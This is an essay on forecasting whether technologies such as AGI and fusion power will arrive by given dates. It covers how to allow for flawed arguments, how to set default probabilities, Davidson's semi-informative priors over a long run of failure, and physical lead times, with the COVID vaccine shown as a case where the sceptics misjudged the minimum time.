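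Newcomb's book also shows why a forecaster should note when evidence goes out of date. When it came out in 1906, the Wrights had already flown 24 miles without landing, though few people knew or believed it. In 1911 the aviator Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" alongside news of the flight.

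### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Newcomb's mistakes are easy to see now. A forecaster who checks a current argument and finds no such mistakes may simply have missed them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)*

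*P(X|A)* means the probability of *X* if the argument is sound, and it is the only one of these numbers that the argument itself provides. Suppose a forecaster argues that a technology has a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2035. A planner thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and that the technology would have a 10% chance if the argument fails. The planner's total is

0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%

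That is about eleven times the forecaster's figure and just above a 1% threshold. Over nine tenths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Refining the 0.1% would hardly help, since the total would still be 1% even if the forecaster had argued that the technology was impossible.

Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000. With the same 10% fallback for the case where the argument is unsound, an estimate that low is justified only if the chance of the argument being unsound is less than 1 in 500. Few arguments about the future of a technology are that reliable.

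Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Newcomb's main failure was in his model, since his calculations were correct but described the wrong machine.

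The chance that an argument is sound is roughly the chance that its theory is adequate, times the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculation is correct. If those are 98%, 95% and 97%, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound.

To gauge how often mistakes occur, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. These figures are only a rough guide to how often technology forecasts fail. A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, and a forecast can fail because of a premise that no journal would treat as a mistake.

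### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider might destroy the Earth, for example by creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists put the chance of such a disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' figure.

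The reasoning did contain a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is not enough evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they estimated an even lower risk, less than 1 in a trillion per year. So finding a flaw in an argument for a low probability does not show that the probability is high.

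Most of the worry about the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, concerned black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. If they were stable and had no charge, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second and third arguments each cover some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

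Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small carries almost no information, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger.

Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

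A physicist could reply that 0.15% is still far too high. To destroy the Earth, the collider would have to produce black holes that were stable and grew quickly, and a flaw in the safety case doesn't make all three likely. This seems a good reply, although each step would need its own evidence. The reply is much weaker for a technology that people want. Unlike a black hole that would destroy the planet, a fusion plant is something many people are trying to build, and they will keep trying if an argument against it turns out to be wrong.

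### Where the fallback figure comes from

The fallback, *P(X|not A)*, is usually the hardest number to find. It is the chance a planner would give the technology of arriving if they set the argument aside, and it has to come from a base rate or from other arguments and models. It is not the chance that the technology arrives if the forecaster's *conclusion* is wrong, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. The table shows how much the choice of fallback matters for the same 0.1% argument.

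| Chance the argument is sound | Fallback 1% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28% | 2.08% | 6.08% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 1.09% | 3.09% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.40% |

At a threshold of 1%, an argument that is 90% likely to be sound is enough if the fallback is 1%, but not if it is 10%. A critic could defeat almost any exclusion by choosing a high fallback without justifying it. That fallback would also be an assumption, and the critic should test it the same way as the forecaster's premises.

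Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise an extremely low probability estimate, because nearly any alternative is higher. This is their reply to the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. For extremely high estimates, the effect is to lower them. Suppose an argument gives a technology a 99.9% chance of arriving, but the argument is only 90% likely to be sound. If the technology has a 40% chance of arriving when the argument is unsound, its overall chance is about 94%.

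Independent arguments make it much easier to rule out a technology by a given date, even though each argument might be flawed. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail only 1% of the time, provided their failures are unrelated. If the technology has a 10% chance of arriving on time when both fail, that case adds only 0.1 percentage points to its overall chance. Two arguments against fusion that both assume expensive magnets are not independent, because cheap magnets would defeat both.

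### What to believe by default

People often disagree about what to believe before anyone has offered a good argument. Some assume "it won't happen" by default. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander attacks one version of this, the reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people used to reason this way about when advanced AI would arrive. His main target is the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, that human extinction is one "distant possibility" among many, and that society should press ahead.

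Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that inventions have never killed everyone, so the base rate is near zero. Alexander answers with another reference class, in which more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. Cowen might mean that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But the outcomes are not equally likely, and anyone can make the list longer. Or Cowen might mean that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way in early 2020, when they told people there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans.

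A better defence of Cowen is to read him as advising what to do when nobody can forecast, rather than as forecasting that AI will be safe. He points out that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press either, and that it was still good that people went ahead with fire. But advice to go ahead still depends on how likely the bad outcomes are, and Cowen calls them only "distant", without giving a probability.

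Alexander's own default, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, does not work for dates. A forecaster who knows nothing about when fusion will arrive would give 50% each to 2027–2031, 2032–2036 and 2037–2041. That adds up to 150%, but fusion can first arrive in only one of those periods, so the total can't exceed 100%. The 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into two, just as Cowen's 1% would come from dividing them into a hundred, so ignorance alone doesn't justify either a low or a high probability for a given period.

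In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, looked for a starting point in facts about the world. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He agreed that "That's too wild" is a reasonable first reaction. He thought such reactions usually come from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, someone who hears that a startup will be the next Google thinks of all the startups that weren't. He then looked for the equivalent simple view of AI.

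Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is, in some sense, the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He argued that recent centuries are unusual because economies and science have grown so fast, but accepted that the claim still carries a burden of proof. That burden doesn't automatically apply to a claim about when a technology will arrive. Many technologies have arrived in centuries that weren't the most important, and AI could transform the economy in 2036 without making this century the most important.

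For dates, Karnofsky relied more on a report by his colleague Tom Davidson, which used little beyond how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Karnofsky concluded that this starting probability was not much lower than his own estimate, so the burden of proof was not enormous. He also admitted that two centuries of steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

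He was also suspicious of any rule that would lead people who really did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. This is less persuasive, because a rule can be reasonable even if it gives the wrong answer to the few people to whom the rare thing happens. Someone who holds a lottery ticket should expect to lose, even though one person who reasons that way will win.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues for a much heavier burden of proof. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) criticises what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone makes a strong claim about the far future, critics say the evidence is thin, and the defender replies that even a 1% chance would make the claim matter. Thorstad objects that there is no evidence for the 1% either. Anyone can invent a high-stakes story, and he offers one in which everybody in the future has to listen to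 endless Christmas carols. Such stories contradict each other, so most of them must have tiny probabilities.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad had called the evidence for a hypothesis "inconclusive", but that is not enough to set it aside, because an unproven hypothesis can still have a 1% chance of being true. Chappell said his numbers were illustrative and the carol story was far less credible than the hypothesis at issue.

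Chappell's point holds, but Thorstad is right that someone who uses 1% to make a decision needs a reason for that figure. Thorstad's point about competing stories is strongest against detailed scenarios, such as one in which AI arrives in 2031, causes a crisis and then makes humanity safe for a million years. It is much weaker against "AGI by the end of 2040", because the only alternative is "no AGI by the end of 2040" and the two can't both have tiny probabilities.

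A large potential loss lowers the probability a planner needs before acting, but it isn't evidence that the event is coming. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough expert judgements when a decision can't wait. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned of danger without large statistical trials to draw on. It answers the worry about tiny probabilities by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but a sceptic like Thorstad disputes those probabilities.

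People who are confident that a technology will arrive also need to justify their confidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society often depend on beliefs about history rather than technical facts, and that those who call the transformation inevitable have an especially heavy burden of justification. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the rate at which coal output was doubling to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge was more confident that superhuman machines would come than about how anyone would build them. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote that the process could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

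Bayes' rule can be used to measure these burdens. As an illustration, we can start from Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036. To get from there to 0.1%, a sceptic needs evidence about 87 times more probable if AGI is not coming by then than if it is. To get to 90%, an enthusiast needs evidence about 104 times more probable if it is coming than if it is not. Confidence in either direction therefore requires about equally strong evidence, while moving from 8% to 30% requires evidence only about 5 times more probable if AGI is coming by then.

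Someone who starts with a 0.01% probability that the technology will arrive by the given date has already ruled it out, and an enthusiast would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 to raise that probability to 90%. But the conclusion then rests entirely on the starting 0.01%, and the sceptic has to show what observations support that figure.

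## How much a long run without success excludes

Sceptics who give a technology a very low probability often point to a long record of failure. AI researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded their field. If nobody has succeeded by the end of 2026, they will have gone 70 years without success, and it seems natural to expect ten more. The same argument would apply to fusion power, which physicists have been working on for about as long.

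The argument has some force, because seventy failures are good evidence that a technology isn't easy to build. But they are much weaker evidence of whether it is hard or very hard, and a claim that AGI won't arrive by 2036 depends on that difference.

### What seventy failures rule out

Suppose each year of effort has the same chance of success, *p*. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, a run of 70 failures would happen less than once in a thousand times, so the record almost rules out a 10% chance. If *p* were 1%, the run would happen 49% of the time, and if *p* were 0.1%, it would happen 93% of the time.

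A technology with a 1% chance of arriving each year has nearly a 10% chance of arriving within a decade, while one with a 0.1% chance each year has about a 1% chance. But 70 years without success are only 1.9 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one. A forecaster who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after those 70 years, be about 65% sure of the lower rate, and would still give the technology a 4% chance of arriving in the next decade.

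Statisticians have a shortcut, the *rule of three*, for finding the highest annual chance that fits a run of failures reasonably well. They look for the value of *p* at which the run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 70 failures, the exact answer is 4.2% a year, or 35% over a decade. This is a 95% upper bound, not an estimate, so the true chance could be anywhere below it, including zero. But a sceptic whose only evidence is the 70 failures can't reject a forecast of 20% for the next decade. Getting the ten-year bound below 1% would take about 3,000 years of failure.

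### Laplace's rule of succession

To get a single probability instead of a bound, a forecaster has to say how likely each value of *p* was before the failures began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Averaged over all those values of *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* trials all fail after *n* have already failed. The chance of at least one success in those *m* trials is therefore

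*m / (n + m + 1)*

For a single trial this is 1/(*n* + 2), which is *Laplace's rule of succession*.

Davidson started by trying this rule on AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the 2021 report from which Karnofsky took his starting figure of 8%. At the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure and with 16 years left until the end of 2036, the rule gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by then. At the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure and with ten years left, it will give 10/81, or 12%.

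Davidson thought these figures too high, because the rule starts from an absurd position. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time, and using monthly instead of yearly trials raises the chance of AGI in the first ten years to 99%. Davidson compares using the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We know enough about buildings to expect it to last much longer, and enough about ambitious research to expect it to take more than a year.

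When Davidson presented the report for Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended Laplace's rule. The commenter said a high starting probability might not be so absurd, because the people at Dartmouth had been very optimistic. The commenter also argued that the choice of unit stops mattering after a while, and that days and years now give nearly the same answer. Davidson agreed about the units, but pointed out that they stop mattering only once the rule implies that AGI would very probably have arrived already. He accepted the optimism at Dartmouth as a reason to start somewhat higher, though not as high as 50%, because such large advances have very rarely come from so little effort.

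### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's method and let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before anyone has failed. It is convenient to write it as 1/*N*. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that first figure. The name comes from treating the starting belief as if it were a record of earlier successes and failures. Laplace's rule amounts to having already seen one of each.
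- The start date is the year from which failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a certain amount of research or computing.

If the first trial has a 1/*N* chance of success, then after *n* failures, with *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. The chance for the next year falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the updates with ten and a tenth unreasonable and preferred values of *v* between a half and one.

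With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). When the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure for the next *m* trials, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

*m / (N + n + m − 1)*

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability was 1/300. At the end of 2020, this gave a probability of 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%, for AGI by the end of 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is roughly the resulting probability of AGI by the end of 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise the chance for 2027–2036 from 2.6% to 9.6%.

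The table applies the formula to two ten-year periods. The first column of results shows what a forecaster would have said in 1956, and the second shows what the same forecaster would say at the end of 2026, after 70 failures.

| First-trial probability | First ten years of effort | 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
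| 1/1,000 | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Seventy years without AGI sharply lower the forecast of someone who expected it quickly, but hardly change the forecast of someone who expected to wait a thousand years. With these settings, the formula gives at most a 12.5% chance that AGI will arrive in 2027–2036, however optimistic the forecaster was in 1956. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036 must be relying on some other kind of evidence.

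The probability has no such lower limit. For the chance of success in the next ten years to be below 1%, 10/(*N* + 79) has to be below 1/100, so *N* has to be above 921. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* means a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. A forecaster who gets below 1% this way must therefore have thought, before any failures, that AGI would probably take more than 900 years. With *N* = 921, the chance of success in the next ten years was already about 1.1% in 1956, and the 70 failures only bring it down to 1.0%.

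Davidson likewise concluded that, in his framework, a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from the first-trial probability, not from the failures. He allowed that evidence outside the model, such as a good measure of how far away AGI is, might also justify a very low figure.

### Soon or never

The failures can provide most of the case against arrival if the forecaster initially gave some chance to the technology being impossible. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and followed Laplace's rule for the other 80%. Under that rule, 70 failures in a row had a 1 in 71 chance. By the end of 2026 this person would be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible, and would give it a 0.7% chance of arriving by 2036.

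Someone who starts with the same 20% but a first-trial probability of 1/100 ends up only 30% sure that AGI is impossible, and gives AGI a 3.9% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson pointed out in the forum discussion that, oddly, the person who was more optimistic at first can end up more pessimistic. Searching for lost keys shows why this makes sense. Someone who has searched a small drawer twice can be sure the keys aren't in it, because they would have found them, but someone who has searched a forest for an hour can't be sure the keys aren't there.

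A long run of failure can rule out a technology if there was good reason to expect success either quickly or not at all. A chemist who claims that a reaction takes an hour, and has run it for a week with no result, should give up. To make the same argument about AGI, a sceptic would have to argue that AGI, if possible, would probably have taken only a year or so, and few sceptics believe that.

### Choosing the comparison

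Since the failures don't settle *N*, Davidson looked for it in other projects. He used four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
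| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The second class is a check on optimism. If ten fields are each trying to build something revolutionary, and a forecaster gives each a high chance of success every year, the forecaster will predict far more revolutions than have occurred. The third class rests on the assumption that only two developments in history have been comparable to AGI. The conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

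The estimate therefore depends mostly on the first class. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists scientific and technical achievements and finds that they took 78 years on average. Taken at face value, that suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson divided by about three because the list leaves out failures and because AGI may be harder than the achievements on it. That gave him 1/300, or a 25% chance of success in the first century.

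The list's examples also measure different things. One covers the spread of an existing invention, from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. Another runs from 1895 to the completion of the standard model of particle physics in the 1970s, but no physicist in 1895 was aiming at the standard model. According to the supplement itself, fields may succeed less often when they have to reach a goal named in advance. Averaging such examples can show that large advances often take decades rather than millennia, but it can't distinguish 1/300 from 1/900.

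Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. For the years 2027–2036, a range from 1/100 to 1/900 gives probabilities from 5.6% down to 1.0%. His preferred range extended slightly further, to 1/1,000, which gives 0.9%. A sceptic could reasonably start from 1/1,000, but the resulting exclusion doesn't count as evidence-based, because it no longer holds at 1/300, which has at least as much support.

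Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. The ancient ambitions would presumably give a much lower first-trial probability, although people did fly to the moon. To decide whether AGI belongs with them, a forecaster has to ask what people knew when they started. Davidson argued that AGI is different because human brains show that general intelligence is possible and because most experts think that people can build it; alchemists had neither kind of evidence.

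A commenter in the Open Philanthropy discussion worried that Davidson had counted the failures twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it, so a forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability for that reason has already counted the failures before lowering it again for each year without success. Davidson replied that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate almost all work. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case his estimates were too low.

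This mistake is easy to make with any technology. An engineer choosing a first-trial probability for fusion today can't forget the last 70 years. One remedy is to take the probability from projects other than fusion, or from what physicists wrote before fusion research began.

### When the count starts and what it counts

A sceptic might argue that the run of failures should be counted from 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, that would cut Davidson's 2020 estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%, well below a 1% threshold.

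But this treats a year of Bronze Age farming as equally likely to produce AGI as a year of modern computer science. Davidson also tried weighting each year by how much technology advanced in it. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then counted as only 139 trials, and the estimate rose back to 5.0%. Weighting by population or economic growth gave similar results. The number of years without success means little unless we know how hard people were trying. For example, a disease that three laboratories have studied for fifty years has had less attention than one that three hundred have studied for ten.

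The count can also start later. Davidson considered starting it in 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford a machine with computing power comparable to the brain's. Starting then discards most of the failures and raises the figure from 8.9% to 12%.

Counting trials in calendar years also leaves out the rapid growth in research effort since 1956. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that all AI researchers have worked. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the total required. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

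He set the first-trial probability so that the formula would give the same answer as before for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research grows about 11% a year, so each year of it counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. By the end of 2020 the field had in effect failed about 160 times instead of 64, but it would make about 40 more attempts by 2036 instead of 16. With *N* still at 300, the formula gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years.

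If the same growth continues, the estimate for 2027–2036 is about 5%, and the sceptic needs an *N* of about 2,300 instead of 921 to get it below 1%. This definition gives more weight to both past failures and future attempts, but the added weight on future attempts has the larger effect when *N* is high.

Davidson's other definition was a 1% increase in the most computing used to develop any single AI system. This raised his central estimate to 15%, although one of his tables gives 13% after allowing for other choices of input. Computing had become far cheaper since 1956. He expected its price to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to grow from about $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. Part of the increase in his estimate came from giving half the weight to counting failures only from when AI systems began to use roughly brain-like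 amounts of computing.

For his overall estimate of 8%, he starts with equal weight on the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. For the low estimate of 1%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaves out computing and puts 20% on impossibility. For the high estimate of 18%, he uses 1/100, relies mostly on researchers and computing, and usually starts the count late. The low and high estimates differ because he makes different assumptions about the same record of failure.

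### Objections to the model

Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so the chance of success can't have been the same every year. Davidson accepted this objection and tested versions of the model in which researchers have to solve several problems, so that success is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely later. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems, and to 6.9% with a hundred.

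The estimate rises because any probability of success that can't be assigned to the early years has to be assigned to later ones. This result depends on not knowing how many of the problems remain. If a sceptic can show that several are unsolved and unrelated, the probability can be much lower, but then the evidence is about those problems, and the number of failed years adds little.

Another difficulty is that a single probability doesn't show how little evidence supports it. An insurer's 8%, counted from thousands of accidents, looks the same as Davidson's 8%. Davidson partly addresses this by giving a range of 1% to 18% and showing which input produced which result. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, noted that readers of an ideal mathematical paper can find the assumptions at the start, while in other papers they have to search the whole text. Readers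 of Davidson's long report do have to search for some assumptions, but he says in the summary that the first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to estimate.

One commenter on the forum raised the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom had found in the collider case, which is that people can only observe a history in which they survived. This makes the past failures to build AGI weaker evidence, but only to the extent that an early AGI would have killed everyone.

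The model's most serious limitation is that it does not account for how good AI systems are or how fast they are improving. Davidson left this out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He warned that this made his near-term probabilities too high, since in 2021 AI was plainly not about to become AGI. A forecaster who can rule out the next few years can count them as failures in advance. When Davidson did this for the years to the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Extending this to the end of 2028 lowered it to about 4%.

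The adjustment can also go the other way if AI systems are improving faster than a count of failures suggests. The model counts a year as one failure whether researchers learn nothing or solve the second-to-last problem. An electricity company assessing fusion should therefore consider what physicists achieved in those 70 years as well as the length of time.

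## Physical limits and lead times

Several steps must still be completed before fusion plants can deliver power, and a forecaster can estimate the shortest time each could take. If even one of them can't be finished by a given date, the plants won't be ready by then.

A distiller who fills a cask in October 2026 can't sell twelve-year-old whisky from it before October 2038. We can be sure of this without knowing the distiller's skill or finances, because problems with either could only make a sale by then less likely. A necessary step that can't be finished by a given date is therefore the strongest reason to say a technology won't arrive by then.

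Write *D* for the technology arriving by the date, and *N* for somebody finishing the necessary step by then. The technology can arrive with the step or without it, and it can't arrive with the step more often than the step itself gets finished. So

*P(D) ≤ P(N) + P(D without N)*

A forecaster can rule the technology out at a 1% threshold only if the two terms on the right sum to less than 1%. Forecasters can underestimate the first term by treating the past record as the minimum time, since somebody with more money or different rules could beat it. They can underestimate the second by assuming that an unnecessary step is required. For example, someone who only wants whisky that *tastes* twelve years old might get it sooner by using smaller casks. Newcomb likewise assumed, wrongly, that flying machines needed a new metal.

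### Fusion and 1% of the world's electricity

The claim that fusion will not supply 1% of the world's electricity by the end of 2030 passes both tests. The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, so 1% is roughly 300 TWh a year, or an average of 34 gigawatts (GW). Power stations stop for repairs, so if each one runs 85% of the time, the world would need about 40 GW of fusion capacity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is planning a 400-megawatt plant called ARC. Supplying 1% would take about a hundred plants of that size, or about 120 if demand for electricity grows by 3% a year.

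No fusion plant has ever supplied a public grid. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, isn't due to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039 and will never generate electricity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, expects to open its ARC power plant in the early 2030s, after testing a smaller machine. Helion, another American company, has promised Microsoft at least 50 megawatts from a plant due to start in 2028, but the world will still need 800 times as much even if that plant opens on time.

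Construction may take longer than licensing. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion plants under the rules it uses for particle accelerators, which are less strict than those for fission reactors. But Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) notes that the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, and even Japan's fastest nuclear reactors took about four. From early October 2026, 51 months remain until the end of 2030. If construction took four years, builders would have to start a hundred plants by the end of 2026, using an untested design.

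Four years is only a peacetime record, though. In 1943–44 the United States built the B Reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for atomic bombs, in about 11 months. If builders could also put up a fusion plant in a year, they would have until the end of 2029 to prove a design and start all hundred plants. But they would still have to connect 40 GW in about a year. The fission industry connected only around 30 GW a year at its peak in the mid-1980s, three decades after its first plant supplied a grid.

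Fuel is a separate obstacle. Most designs, including ARC, burn tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Producing one gigawatt of fusion heat for a year uses about 56 kilograms of it. If the plants turn 40% of their heat into electricity, an average output of 34 GW would take nearly 5 tonnes of tritium a year, but the world's civilian stock is only around 25 to 30 kilograms. The plants would have to make the rest from lithium, which nobody has done at anything near that scale. Helion plans to use a different fuel, but it would still have to build hundreds of plants in the time available.

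For the claim to fail, somebody would have to demonstrate a working design within two or three years, and buyers would have to order about a hundred plants before the first had any operating record. Suppliers would then have to build them several times faster than ordinary power stations. Advanced AI might speed up the design work, but the builders would still need sites, turbines and grid connections. Putting the probability of all this below 1 in 1,000 seems safe, even with some doubt about the argument, because the probability would still be low if the argument were wrong. Fission took more than ten years to get from its first grid-connected plant to 1% of world electricity. Solar power rose from about 0.15% to 1% in roughly five years, but factories were already making panels in huge numbers when that rise began.

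The same lead times don't rule out a single fusion plant supplying a grid by the end of 2030, because Helion has already begun building one. To put the probability of that below 1%, a forecaster would need evidence that Helion's machine won't work. The lead times also don't rule out a first plant by the end of 2039, because thirteen years is long enough to test a design and build it.

### The four-year vaccine record

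In early 2020 many people thought that lead times ruled out a COVID-19 vaccine within the year. The record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, set by the drug company Merck with its mumps vaccine. Maurice Hilleman, a Merck scientist, had taken a sample of the virus from his sick daughter in 1963, and the company won a licence for the vaccine in 1967. But in February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that a first COVID-19 vaccine could be ready in 18 months, and the American official Anthony Fauci spoke of a year to a year and a half. In April Stuart Thompson of the *New York Times* calculated that a vaccine on the usual timetable would arrive in 2036, and showed how shortcuts might bring the date forward. In July Merck's chief executive, Kenneth Frazier, cited the mumps record and said that people who promised a vaccine by the end of 2020 were doing the public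 a grave disservice.

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The United States followed on 11 December and authorised Moderna's vaccine a week later.

The sceptics were right that a vaccine must go through design, testing, manufacture and review, but they overestimated the minimum time. The four years spent on the mumps vaccine included a lot of waiting that developers in 2020 could avoid.

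| Step | How developers saved time in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Finding a target | Earlier work on the related diseases SARS and MERS had picked out the virus's spike protein, and shown how to hold it in the right shape |
| Making a candidate | Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, which let them start from a genetic sequence without growing the virus |
| Trials | Companies overlapped stages that they would normally run one after another |
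| Manufacture | Governments and companies paid for doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked |
| Review | Regulators read the data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete file |

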